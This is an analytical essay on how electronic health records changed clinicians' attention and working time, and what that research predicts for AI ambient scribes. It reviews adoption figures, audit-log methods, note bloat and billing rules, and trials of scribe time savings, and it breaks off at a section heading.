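# What electronic health records teach about AI and clinicians' attention

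## Electronic records, ambient scribes and clinicians' attention

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians read and write patient notes, place orders, receive alerts and answer messages. An ambient scribe is a newer AI tool that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note for the clinician to check and sign. For about two decades, researchers have measured how EHRs changed where doctors and nurses look during a visit, how long they spend on the record and what they overlook. Hospitals are now adopting scribes mainly to relieve the documentation burden, meaning the time and mental effort that the record takes. Whether the older research can predict how scribes will affect clinicians' attention depends on what caused the EHR's effects, because a scribe removes some of those causes and leaves others in place.

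### How American medicine left paper

In a clinic, the EHR replaces the paper chart, the prescription pad and the tray of test results. *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records*, from the US government's health IT office (ONC), defines a medical practice's "basic" EHR as one that handles seven things: patient demographics, problem lists, medication lists, clinicians' notes, medication orders, laboratory results and imaging results. A doctor typically opens the record before the visit, reads and types in it while the patient talks, and finishes the note afterwards.

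In 2008 only 9% of US hospitals and 17% of office-based physicians had such a system. On February 17, 2009, President Obama signed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of that year's economic stimulus law. It offered hospitals and physicians payments through Medicare, the federal insurance for older Americans, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. To qualify, physicians had to show that they were "meaningfully using" a certified EHR, as the federal health agency CDC explained. The rules grew more demanding over three stages, and the first required physicians to meet 15 core objectives and five more chosen from a menu of ten. The payments shrank over time and were replaced by financial penalties for those without a certified system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic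 and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. Congress's budget office expected the programme to cost $32.7 billion over 2009–2019. The subsidies began at $27 billion and later passed $35 billion, according to Healthcare IT News' *10 years on from meaningful use, major progress despite the challenges* (2019).

The incentive payments seem to have worked. By December 2013, 87% of hospitals had received at least one, according to ONC's *Hospital EHR Adoption* (2021). Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested the effect by comparing eligible and ineligible hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption rose 3.2% a year before the incentives and 14.2% a year afterwards, according to the hospital association's summary, AHA (2017). The National Academy of Medicine's *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* notes that ineligible hospitals gained much less, so a general shift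 towards computers is unlikely to explain the rise.

The 2026 edition of ONC's *National Trends* puts adoption of electronic health records at 76% of hospitals and 51% of office-based physicians in 2014, and at over 99% and 91% in 2024. (Older ONC tables give 97% of hospitals for 2014 because they switch that year from counting basic systems to counting certified ones.) Other countries reached a similar point by different routes. General practitioners in England, for example, also type their notes straight into an electronic record during the visit.

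Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026) that a doctor using paper records could scribble a few words and still make eye contact. He says employers, insurers, malpractice lawyers and quality-measurement programmes then used the EHR to require particular content in the note. Notes filled with checkboxes, and doctors began completing them in the evening, during "pajama time".

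### From the consulting room to the signed note

Clinicians vary in how consistently they ask patients for permission to use an ambient scribe. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) observed clinics in the English Midlands, where clinicians typically greeted the patient, asked for explicit consent and only then started recording. Consent was less routine in *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of UK general practitioners, in which 63% of those who used a scribe said they routinely sought it.

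*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) reviews what happens next. A microphone in a phone, tablet or computer picks up the voices and the room noise. The device measures the signal's strength thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. Every later stage works only from those numbers, so if the doctor sees a swollen ankle and does not mention it, the later stages have no record of it.

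Speech recognition software then estimates which words were most likely spoken. Overlapping voices, background noise and specialist vocabulary make this harder. Kuhn also cites research on home-health visits that found transcription was less accurate for Black patients than for White patients. Another program groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. Even when every word is correct, a labelling mistake can change the meaning, for example by turning a doctor's question about chest pain into a symptom that the patient reported.

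The transcript goes to a large language model with instructions about the note's format. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text so far. As it writes, it selects and rearranges what was said. It should include a description of chest pain, leave out a story about the grandchildren, and group two related symptoms that came up ten minutes apart. It can also write that the patient has a symptom they denied, or add a finding that nobody mentioned. Errors in the transcript can carry over into the note as well. In a study that Kuhn tabulates, Anderson and colleagues ran five products on 14 simulated consultations, and 19.5% of the errors in the transcripts reached the notes.

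Finally, the clinician reads the draft, corrects it, adds what is missing and signs it. Whoever signs is responsible for the content. Some scribes place the draft directly in the EHR. Others run separately on a phone, and their users in the English clinics copied and pasted the text into the EHR.

Hospitals have taken up these tools quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from survey answers from 2,203 hospitals that 73% used ambient documentation in 2025, the most common of the 16 uses of AI in the survey. The share of hospitals using generative AI built into the EHR rose from 31.5% in 2024, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, to 61% in 2025.

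Not every clinician in a hospital that has a scribe uses it. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), a study from Emory University, puts adoption at 62.6% among hospitals that use Epic, the largest American EHR vendor, but it counts a hospital as soon as its parent health system has begun to install a tool. Physicians report much lower use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, 28% said they used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The survey put "progress notes" in a separate category, at 30%, so neither figure isolates scribes. Doximity, a company with its own products in this market, found that 29% of physicians used voice-based documentation tools such as scribes in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *Despite concerns,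 AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November more than half of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey said they used AI every day, but that covers AI of every kind, including literature search. Among UK general practitioners, 14% used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% intended to start soon.

### Four kinds of attention in one visit

"Attention" covers several things that researchers measure separately, and one can increase while another decreases. Suppose a 62-year-old woman has a ten-minute appointment because she thinks her blood pressure tablets are making her dizzy. While the doctor looks up the dose, the patient mentions that she now has to stop halfway when she carries her grandson upstairs.

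Gaze is where the doctor is looking. If the doctor looks at the monitor for four of the ten minutes, screen gaze is 40%, which an observer can measure with a stopwatch or a camera. Time is the number of minutes the record takes, both in the room and later that evening. Analysts usually estimate it from the audit log, the EHR's automatic record of who did what and when. Cognitive load is the demand on the doctor's working memory from listening while remembering the dose, the week the dizziness began and a half-typed sentence. Researchers often measure it by asking clinicians to rate it. Noticing is whether the doctor recognizes the remark about the stairs as a possible sign of heart trouble and asks another question. Noticing probably matters most to this patient, but it is the hardest of the four to measure because logs don't record the questions a doctor didn't ask.

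With an ambient scribe, the doctor looks at the patient more and spends less time typing, but must also read the draft note. The doctor no longer has to keep a half-typed sentence in mind, but has to remember to describe the examination aloud. The scribe could lead the doctor to notice more or less. Watching the patient may help the doctor see that she is short of breath as she speaks, but no longer writing anything down may make it easier to miss her remark about the stairs. The draft offers a second chance to catch the remark, unless the language model has left it out as small talk about a grandson.

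Therefore, a study that reports better eye contact or less time spent using the record does not show whether doctors notice more of what patients tell them, or less.

### When a lesson from EHRs applies

Unless we know why EHRs affected clinicians' attention, using those effects to predict what AI will do is little better than guessing. If research identifies the cause of an effect, we can expect the effect to recur when that cause is also present with an ambient scribe, and to shrink or reverse when the scribe removes it.

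Both outcomes appeared in the English pilot. Typing had drawn clinicians' eyes to the screen. With the scribe, they generally stopped typing, and many told Cresswell and colleagues that eye contact had improved. Before the pilot, several of the same clinicians had said they wrote detailed notes to protect themselves in case of a legal complaint. The scribe did not remove that worry, and at follow-up several of them valued the tool for capturing more detail for defensive purposes. These findings come from interviews conducted a few weeks into a small pilot, so they show that both effects can occur but not how common either is.

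Four differences between EHRs and scribes bear on which causes are present. Enthusiasts mention choice most. The government paid for EHRs and then penalised those who went without. No comparable law promotes scribes, and *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, the Cleveland Clinic's account of its rollout, attributes their rapid uptake largely to demand from clinicians. A doctor who dislikes the tool can usually stop using it, as some general practitioners in the English pilot did. Choice also inflates satisfaction figures that count only users. At UCSF about 70% of physicians use the scribe and about 90% of those say they love it, so roughly 63% of the physicians who have access both use it and say they love it.

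The choice may also be narrower than it looks. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic were about 20 percentage points more likely to have generative AI than hospitals using other vendors, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. In 2024, hospitals that evaluated their older predictive AI less thoroughly were more likely to be early adopters of generative AI. Clinicians' enthusiasm does not explain either pattern. Wachter himself says that a scribe has "almost become an expectation of practice".

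The second difference, typing, favours scribes most clearly. Scribes remove much of the keyboard work that EHRs added to the visit. The gain depends on how much typing there was to remove. The English general practitioners had mostly become quick at writing short notes and saw little advantage in switching. Using the scribe also added tasks, such as cutting extraneous detail from the draft and adding missing medication doses.

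EHRs mostly store what a clinician enters, but an ambient scribe selects and words the content of the note, so it can produce a fluent sentence that corresponds to nothing in the visit. EHR research is less useful on this point. A closer precedent may be the human scribes, mostly premedical students, who sat in on UCSF consultations ten years ago and typed for the doctor.

Scribes also improve much faster than EHRs did. An error rate from 2025 may describe a product that its maker has since replaced, and Cresswell and colleagues point out that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to a tool that changes during the study. Better microphones and models should reduce transcription errors, but they won't change insurers' documentation rules, and clinicians may read a more accurate draft less carefully, a danger that Wachter acknowledges.

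### A repeat of the EHR, or an exception to it

Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Déjà Vu?*, take the EHR years as a warning. They write that widespread adoption after HITECH brought clinician burnout, workarounds and mixed results for safety and quality. In the AI era, they say, the legal and regulatory context has changed, the workforce has less capacity to absorb new work, and everything moves faster. The last two differences seem to make a repeat of those problems more likely. They advise hospitals to respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce and plan for the long term. Generative AI has spread faster than EHRs did in the subsidised years from 2011 to 2014, and Richwine and colleagues expect that pace to make it hard to settle on good practice and governance, as it was with EHRs.

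The English pilot gives some support to these worries. None of the participants wanted a full rollout of the integrated scribe at that stage, although most were cautiously optimistic about later versions. One general practitioner said that the software "made my life harder rather than easier".

Wachter expects something better, and his argument in Medical Economics goes beyond the satisfaction figures. Medical AI in the 1970s and 1980s started with diagnosis, where the problem was hardest and a mistake could kill, whereas scribes started with a chore that doctors hated and that assistants without medical training had already shown they could do. As a result, someone told him, scribes are the first information technology that people run to the chief information officer's office to ask for. He acknowledges that scribes save less than the five or ten minutes a visit once hoped for, that they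 don't reduce the many emails patients send, and that the doctor may lose some of the thinking that went into typing a note. He still thinks the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, chiefly because scribes let a doctor listen.

The two camps disagree more about what went wrong with EHRs than about scribes. If the main problem was typing, a scribe should fix much of it. But Wachter himself, in his history of the bloated note, puts much of the blame on outside parties who found that they could demand more documentation, and those parties remain. Because a scribe makes a long note almost effortless to produce, it makes their demands easier to meet and perhaps makes new ones easier to add. The minutes it saves can also be taken for more work. Wachter asks whether a manager should turn five saved minutes into "five more minutes on the hamster wheel", and answers that a health system that wants happier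 doctors and patients probably should not take all of them.

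## How electronic records filled the clinician's working day

Whether a scribe can save doctors time depends on how they spend it. In *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (Sinsky, Colligan and colleagues, 2016), observers followed 57 American physicians in family medicine, internal medicine, cardiology and orthopaedics for 430 hours. The physicians spent 27.0% of the office day face to face with patients and 49.2% on the EHR and other desk work, or nearly two hours of desk work for every hour with patients. In the exam room, they spent 52.9% of their time in direct contact with patients and 37.0% on the EHR and desk work. The 21 physicians who also kept evening diaries reported another one to two hours of work a night, most of it in the EHR.

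The practices had volunteered and were high-performing, so the average clinic may look different. The 49.2% also covers all desk work, so the EHR's own share is unknown. Tai-Seale, Olson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Electronic Health Record Logs Indicate That Physicians Split Time Evenly* that the five specialists who worked with a human scribe spent 43.9% of their time with patients, against 23.1% for specialists without one. Five doctors are too few to settle anything, but the gap is large.

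Tai-Seale and colleagues found a more even split in the audit logs of 471 primary care physicians in a California health system. Those physicians logged 3.08 hours a day on visits and 3.17 hours on "desktop medicine", which covers notes, messages, refills and test results. The results differ from those of the 2016 study partly because the California researchers counted everything between the first and last click in the exam room as visit time, including typing, whereas the 2016 observers counted typing as desk work.

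*Tethered to the EHR* (Arndt, Beasley and colleagues, 2017) used three years of logs from 142 family physicians in Wisconsin. A full-time physician spent 355 minutes of each weekday in the EHR, 86 of them outside clinic hours (the researchers spread weekend work over the five weekdays). Writing notes took 84 minutes, reading earlier notes 60, refills and test results 55, and orders 43. The researchers estimated the whole working day at 11.4 hours. But 72% of these physicians did clinical work for less than nine-tenths of a full-time week, so for most of them this figure is scaled up from a part-time load.

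More recent figures are higher. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2024), in *More Tethered to the EHR*, measured EHR time per eight hours of scheduled appointments at the same university's health system. Among 141 primary care physicians, it rose from 363 minutes in the year before the pandemic to 391 in the year to March 2023. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* gives nearly six hours for American physicians in general. In Wisconsin, notes contributed little to the rise. They took 2.9 minutes more, while orders took 23.1 minutes more and the inbox 14.0. By the end, notes accounted for 128 of the 391 minutes, so a tool that only writes notes leaves about two-thirds of the EHR work unchanged.

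### How a click becomes a minute

Most of these figures come from audit logs. Analysts infer the minutes from the time between entries, because the logs don't record duration. Tai-Seale and colleagues started a block of time when a physician opened a patient's record on a particular computer and ended it when the physician switched to another patient or computer. They excluded the time between blocks, so a visit in which the physician never used the computer counted as zero minutes.

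Measuring time is harder when a record stays open while nothing happens. Arndt and colleagues stopped counting after 90 seconds without an entry, while Epic's measure stops after five seconds. Cerner, another large vendor, counts a minute as active if it contains more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement, and it also counts stretches in which entries come less than 45 seconds apart, according to a 2022 correction to a review by Rule, Melnick and Apathy. The review, *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (2022), covered 58 articles that measured active time, 24 of which did not explain how they defined it.

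Suppose a doctor opens an old discharge letter, reads it for 40 seconds without touching the mouse, scrolls once, and then talks to the patient for 80 seconds with the letter still on the screen. If pauses of up to 90 seconds between actions count as EHR work, the full two minutes count, including the conversation. A five-second limit would miss almost all of that time, including the 40 seconds of reading.

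The way note-writing time is measured can change the result several times over. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) used Cerner's measure and found that family doctors and internists spent a little under six minutes per visit on notes. *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) measured from the first keystroke until the doctor saved the note, with a 60-second cut-off, and found about 31 minutes. The doctors in the second study worked at one academic centre, UCSF, so some of the gap may be real, but it would be surprising if differences between the doctors alone explained a fivefold gap.

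 The different clock rules probably account for much of it.

The five-second rule matters more when doctors use a scribe, because checking a draft is mostly reading. *More Tethered to the EHR* acknowledges that the rule probably undercounts EHR time, especially time spent reading notes. A doctor who used to type for four minutes and now reads a draft for two could appear to have saved nearly four minutes instead of two.

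Definitions of after-hours work vary. Epic's "pajama time" counts charting on weekdays outside a fixed working day. *Quantifying the impact of telemedicine and patient medical advice request messages* counts all EHR time more than half an hour before or after scheduled patient hours, plus all EHR time on days without patients. Only the second definition includes a part-time doctor clearing her inbox at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday when she has no patients.

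Logs have held up fairly well against direct observation. The California visit lengths averaged two minutes shorter than an observer's measurements and three minutes shorter than audio recordings. In a check of 101 visits in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, physicians' log-in and log-off times were within about 20 seconds of the observers' on average, though individual visits varied more. Logs are therefore a good record of when someone used the computer, but a weaker measure of how much of that time was work. Comparisons are safest within a single study that used the same rule for counting time throughout.

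### Where the work came from

American insurers pay for an office visit according to its "level", and until 2021 the level depended partly on how many items of history and examination the note contained. A doctor treating a sore knee could help justify a higher level by also recording answers to questions about the heart, bowels and skin. *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department* describes these counts as numerical standards that encouraged copying and rote box-checking. In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) found that notes for level 4 visits were 28% longer than notes for level 3 visits. The billing rules may have contributed to this difference, but patients with more complicated problems also need longer notes.

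Quality reporting adds to the data that clinicians must enter. Insurers use measures such as mammography and vaccination rates to set pay, and much of the responsibility falls on primary care, according to *Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics*. Doctors therefore have to record a conversation about screening in a form that software can count. Arndt and colleagues also describe "hard stops", which prevent a doctor from continuing until she has acknowledged, for example, a review of medicines after a hospital stay. It is unclear how many minutes all this takes, because none of the 15 categories into which they sorted EHR work is quality reporting. The time is counted under documentation, problem lists and other categories instead.

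Electronic records let clinicians fill notes with text they haven't typed. Templates insert standard headings and phrases and can pull in medication lists and test results. Copying forward pastes in what the clinician wrote last time. Rule and colleagues analysed 2.7 million outpatient notes from Oregon Health & Science University and found that the median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Over the same years, the share of a typical note that repeated the same author's previous note on that patient word for word rose from 47.9% to 58.8%. Clinicians call this growth and repetition "note bloat". In 2018, clinicians typed 29.4% of the text themselves. Templates supplied 55.9%, and copying, the usual target of complaints, supplied 14.7%.

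Notes with more templated or copied text were longer, though an observational study cannot prove that templates and copying caused the length. Newer staff also wrote longer notes than colleagues who had joined earlier, and nobody knows why. The move from paper does not explain the longer notes, because the university had used the same EHR since 2006. Some of the burden of the extra text falls on whoever reads the record next. Templates can insert normal examination findings that nobody observed, and important information can be hard to find in a long note.

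Doctors could once ask aloud for an X-ray and leave the form to someone else, but with electronic order entry, many now enter the request themselves. *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* found that other team members contributed to only 4.7% of the median primary care physician's orders in 2021. In the Wisconsin clinics, time on orders rose from 39 to 62 minutes per eight clinic hours between 2019 and 2023. Software is only part of the cause, since some health systems restrict who may enter a doctor's verbal orders. Rule and colleagues credit electronic records with safer use of medicines, so the time may have had some benefit, but Arndt and colleagues saw minimal evidence that order entry itself made patients safer.

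Patient messages are the newest and fastest-growing source of work. The federal incentive programme required hospitals to give patients electronic access to their records, and *Impact of Health Care Policies on Patient Portal Adoption and Engagement* recounts how this spread the online portals that patients now use to write to their doctors. AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026) reports a study of records from more than 2,000 hospitals, in which messages rose from 0.99 per patient a year in 2020 to 2.50 in 2025. Messages did not replace office visits, which rose by 17%, and telephone calls fell by only 6%. *More Tethered to the EHR* cites earlier research in which each additional message was associated with 2.32 more minutes of EHR time a day.

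When physicians see fewer patients, their EHR work falls by less than their visits do. *Changes In Primary Care Physicians' Electronic Health Record Patterns* (2026) compared 772 primary care physicians who cut their visits with 16,477 who did not. A year later, the first group's visits had fallen by 32.6% and their EHR time by 21.2%, relative to the second group. The first group's patients had also become more complex, which explains some of the difference. Patients also still need refills and answers between appointments.

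### Software or payment rules?

The average American clinical note is four times as long as notes in other countries, according to an article by Downing and colleagues that Healio (2018) summarises. MDedge reports a similar ratio, three to four times, from Epic's analysis of its own customers' notes. This suggests that the software alone does not make notes long, since doctors who use it elsewhere write shorter ones. Downing and colleagues blame American documentation requirements, but countries also differ in how often patients sue, how long visits last and who else writes in the record, any of which might affect note length.

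The 2021 reform is a better test because the rules changed while the country and the software stayed the same. From January 1 that year, doctors could choose the billing level of an outpatient visit by the time it took or by the complexity of their decisions, and the itemised history and examination no longer counted towards that level. If those requirements had kept notes long, notes should have become shorter after the change.

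Apathy, Hare and colleagues studied more than 300,000 clinicians who used Epic. A summary for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, describes an immediate shift towards the two most expensive billing levels after the reform. Dermatologists went from billing 22% of visits at level 4 to 34%. Note length and writing time did not change. In a 2023 study, Maisel and colleagues followed 18,392 physicians on Cerner for a year and found savings of 7 to 16 seconds per visit, depending on the specialty, compared with the 19 seconds the government had expected. Writing time was already falling slightly before the reform, so the reform may have caused little of even that small saving.

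Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023), in *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'*, looked further ahead, using 1.7 billion notes from Epic's customers. Between May 2020 and April 2023, the average note grew by 8.1%, from 4,628 to 5,002 characters, while the time spent writing it fell by 11.1%, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. May 2020 is an awkward starting point because the pandemic had disrupted normal practice. Still, notes did not get shorter overall, although about 40% of clinicians shortened theirs.

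The reform may have relieved doctors in a way that logged time doesn't measure. When Maisel and colleagues surveyed primary care physicians at UCSF in March 2022, 84% said they spent less time and effort on the "review of systems", the checklist of symptoms that the old rules had rewarded. Their logged time fell by about one minute in 31, and the physicians who reported the most relief were not the ones whose logged time had fallen. The work may have become less tedious without becoming shorter. Doctors who had just been trained on the new rules may also have expected to feel better.

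I think billing rules probably did matter, and that the old text remains because including it takes no effort and so nobody has a reason to remove it. A template built for the old rules keeps inserting the old sections until someone edits it, and fear of a lawsuit is still a reason to leave them in. Payment rules also don't explain everything that fills the day. In Croatian family practices, which do not bill under the American codes, the median number of emails a year rose from 42 in 2019 to 3,669 in 2025, according to *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*.

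### Paper took time too

Doctors wrote notes, looked for charts and filled in forms before they had computers too, and the 2016 and 2017 studies have no paper-era baseline. Studies that compare paper with electronic records have mixed results. *The impact of eHealth use on general practice workload*, a systematic review, found that 62% of the effects reported for EHRs were increases in workload, 26% were reductions and 11% were no change. These percentages don't measure the size of the effects. In one of the favourable studies, doctors reported saving 44 minutes a day after five months with an EHR. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* describes a trial in which clinicians rated their mental workload on ward rounds lower with electronic records than with paper.

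Some British hospitals still use paper records, which allows a direct comparison. Observers in *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* found that resident doctors with electronic records spent 44.1% of their time on tasks that involved no patient and did not need a doctor, compared with 37.3% for those on paper. Even on paper, then, these tasks took more than a third of doctors' time, and hospitals that have kept paper may differ in other ways.

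So the switch from paper probably added work in some places and saved it in others. The later growth in work is better documented. Notes in Oregon got longer and inboxes in Wisconsin filled years after both had gone electronic, so the EHR seems to have given other people a way to keep sending clinicians work, rather than adding a fixed amount.

### What cheaper text predicts for AI

Clinicians produced about 860 characters of notes per minute of writing time in 2020 and about 1,040 in 2023, according to a rough calculation from Epic's figures. They used part of this gain of a fifth to spend less time writing and part to write longer notes. An ambient scribe makes text much quicker to produce, so notes should lengthen again unless the demand for text falls. Early results support this, with progress notes growing by about 259 characters in *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation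 Platform for Clinicians*. The 2021 reform suggests that relaxing one requirement will not be enough to keep notes short, and that someone also has to remove the surplus text. Organisations that cut back on copying and automatic insertion did end up with shorter notes. The prediction would be wrong if notes stayed the same length or shrank as scribes spread, without such an effort or any change in what insurers and lawyers ask for.

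## How much time ambient scribes save and what fills it

In the largest multi-centre study so far, ambient scribes saved about a tenth of the time clinicians spent on notes. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe with 6,772 who did not. All of them saw outpatients at one of five American academic centres: Mass General Brigham, Emory, Yale New Haven, UCSF and the University of California, Davis.

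At four of the five centres, clinicians chose whether to sign up. The researchers counted everyone with access as an adopter, even those who never opened the tool. Their figures therefore show what a hospital gains from offering scribes, which is less than a keen user gains.

### Sixteen minutes per eight hours of appointments

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters. In the raw averages, adopters' documentation time per eight hours of scheduled appointments fell from 161 minutes to 154, while non-adopters' rose from 153 to 160. If adopters' time would otherwise have risen as much as non-adopters' did, scribes saved about 13 minutes, and half of that was an increase that adopters avoided.

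The full analysis also adjusts for each clinician's habits, the month and the number of visits. It measures from when each clinician got the scribe, whereas the raw averages measure from when the first person at that hospital did. It puts the saving on documentation at 16.0 minutes (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3) and the saving on all EHR work at 13.4 minutes (9.1 to 17.7). The saving on all EHR work is only 3% of total EHR time, because adopters had been spending more than seven hours in the EHR for every eight hours of appointments. After-hours work did not change significantly.

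These savings are per eight scheduled patient hours. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* calls them "daily", which is right only for someone with a full clinic every day. At 16 minutes per eight hours, a doctor who sees patients two full days a week would save 32 minutes a week on notes, and a doctor with half-hour appointments would save one minute per patient.

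Other large American studies found savings of a similar size. In a Beth Israel Lahey Health study of 902 clinicians and 1.6 million visits, note time fell by 1.2 minutes per visit, according to Europa Press' *La IA ahorra tiempo a los médicos al redactar informes* (2026). *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 users at the University of Chicago with 478 non-users, weighted to resemble them in specialty, experience and earlier EHR habits. Users spent 1.8 minutes (15.9%) less on notes per appointment. The study excluded clinicians who enrolled but never used the scribe, which probably explains part of the larger saving.

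### Did other EHR work absorb the saving?

Documentation is part of EHR time, so if notes took 16.0 minutes less and the EHR as a whole took only 13.4 minutes less, clinicians must have spent 2.6 minutes more on something else in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest clinicians may have used the time to check documentation, answer messages, deal with test results or read charts. That would fit the growth of inbox and order work in Wisconsin.

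But both figures are estimates, and their confidence intervals overlap so much that the two true savings could be equal. Judging whether they differ requires a confidence interval for the difference itself. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, that interval would run from about two minutes less of other EHR work to more than seven minutes more. The estimates come from the same clinicians, so their errors are probably related and the interval is probably narrower, but the published figures don't allow an exact calculation.

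The gap also changes direction between groups. Attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for a patient's care, saved 13.3 minutes on documentation and 8.2 on total EHR time. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants saved 27.6 minutes on documentation and 39.3 overall, as if the scribe had also reduced their other EHR work. In Chicago, total EHR time also fell more than note time, by 2.4 minutes per appointment compared with 1.8. The 2.6-minute gap is therefore weak evidence that other tasks take up the time saved. The evidence is stronger that most of the time saved on notes did not go back into the EHR.

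### Why frequent users save more

Of the 1,809 adopters, 577 used the scribe in at least half of their visits. This group saved 27.3 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 9.8 minutes for the other adopters. In the hospital's announcement, Rotenstein concludes that health systems should help clinicians become comfortable enough with scribes to use them often.

That may be right, but these clinicians chose how often to use the scribe. A doctor who spends five minutes correcting each draft will stop using it, so frequent use is partly a result of saving time. The frequent users also had more time to save, since before they got the scribe they spent 171 minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, compared with 157 for the others. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians at UCSF, found that the physicians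 who were slowest at documentation made most of the gains.

Frequent users save more time in total partly because they use the scribe in more visits. If it saves a minute per visit, a clinician who uses it in 16 visits saves 12 minutes more than one who uses it in four. In a Stanford emergency department, frequent users saved 72 seconds each time they used the scribe and the rest saved 64, a difference that could be due to chance. The less frequent users would save more time by using the scribe more, provided it worked equally well in the visits where they now choose not to use it, but it may help least in those visits.

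### The UCLA trial

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-month trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Because the physicians didn't choose which group they joined, self-selection couldn't skew the comparison.

Physicians using Nabla went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The control group also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds per note. In the trial's main analysis, Nabla reduced time per note by 9.5%, with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 17.2%. The trial also tested DAX, which reduced it by 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% reduction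 to a 5.9% increase. The intervals overlap, so the trial doesn't establish that Nabla is the better product.

The 23-second saving is an average over all notes, but physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits (33.5% for DAX). If the entire saving came from the visits where they used Nabla, it was about 78 seconds per visit. This figure is rough because physicians chose which visits to record.

Both scribes seemed to help with well-being. Compared with the control group, scores on a 10-to-50 questionnaire about burnout and working conditions improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla. Task load, on a scale of 0 to 400, fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla. Work exhaustion, on a scale of 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 and 0.23, respectively. For Nabla, the intervals for task load and exhaustion just include zero. DAX did at least as well as Nabla on all three measures, even though it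 saved no measurable time. Scribes may help physicians in ways other than saving time, or physicians may have answered the survey more favorably because they knew they had been given a new tool. Lukac and colleagues say these results need confirmation in larger trials.

Physicians reported that the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, with average ratings of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. Omissions and wrong pronouns were the most common. One mild patient safety event occurred. Fewer than 10% of patients declined to be recorded.

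The trial lasted only two months at one academic centre, and physicians may still have been learning to use the tools. Another single-centre randomised trial, cited by Rotenstein and colleagues, found that total EHR time fell but after-hours work did not once the analysis excluded outliers. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, estimates a pooled reduction in documentation time of 0.24 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a reduction of 1.10 to an increase of 0.61, and it rates the certainty of the estimate as low.

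### Seventy-three seconds in an emergency department

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) used audit logs from 10,344 encounters handled by 100 attending physicians at Stanford. With the scribe, physicians spent 72.6 seconds less per encounter on documentation during the shift, a reduction of 28%. They spent 9.1 seconds more on it after the shift, possibly because some left final edits until then. Total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds.

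From their main result, the researchers calculate that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save 24 minutes. Physicians actually used it in 18.2% of encounters. At that rate, the saving is between four and five minutes a shift.

They also used it for easier cases. Patients seen with the scribe were younger and less severely ill, and 30% of them were telemedicine patients, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but a physician can tell that a patient will be straightforward from things the record doesn't capture. They therefore checked whether physicians also spent less time on orders, messages and chart review, as they should have if the scribe cases had simply been easier. For the most part, they did not. A second check, which shuffled the scribe label at random among each physician's encounters, doesn't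 address this problem. The effect disappeared, but it would have done so even if easy patients had caused all of it, because shuffling also breaks any link between scribe use and easy patients.

Stanford's logs also use the five-second inactivity rule, so the true saving may be smaller.

### Why a simulation found 69%

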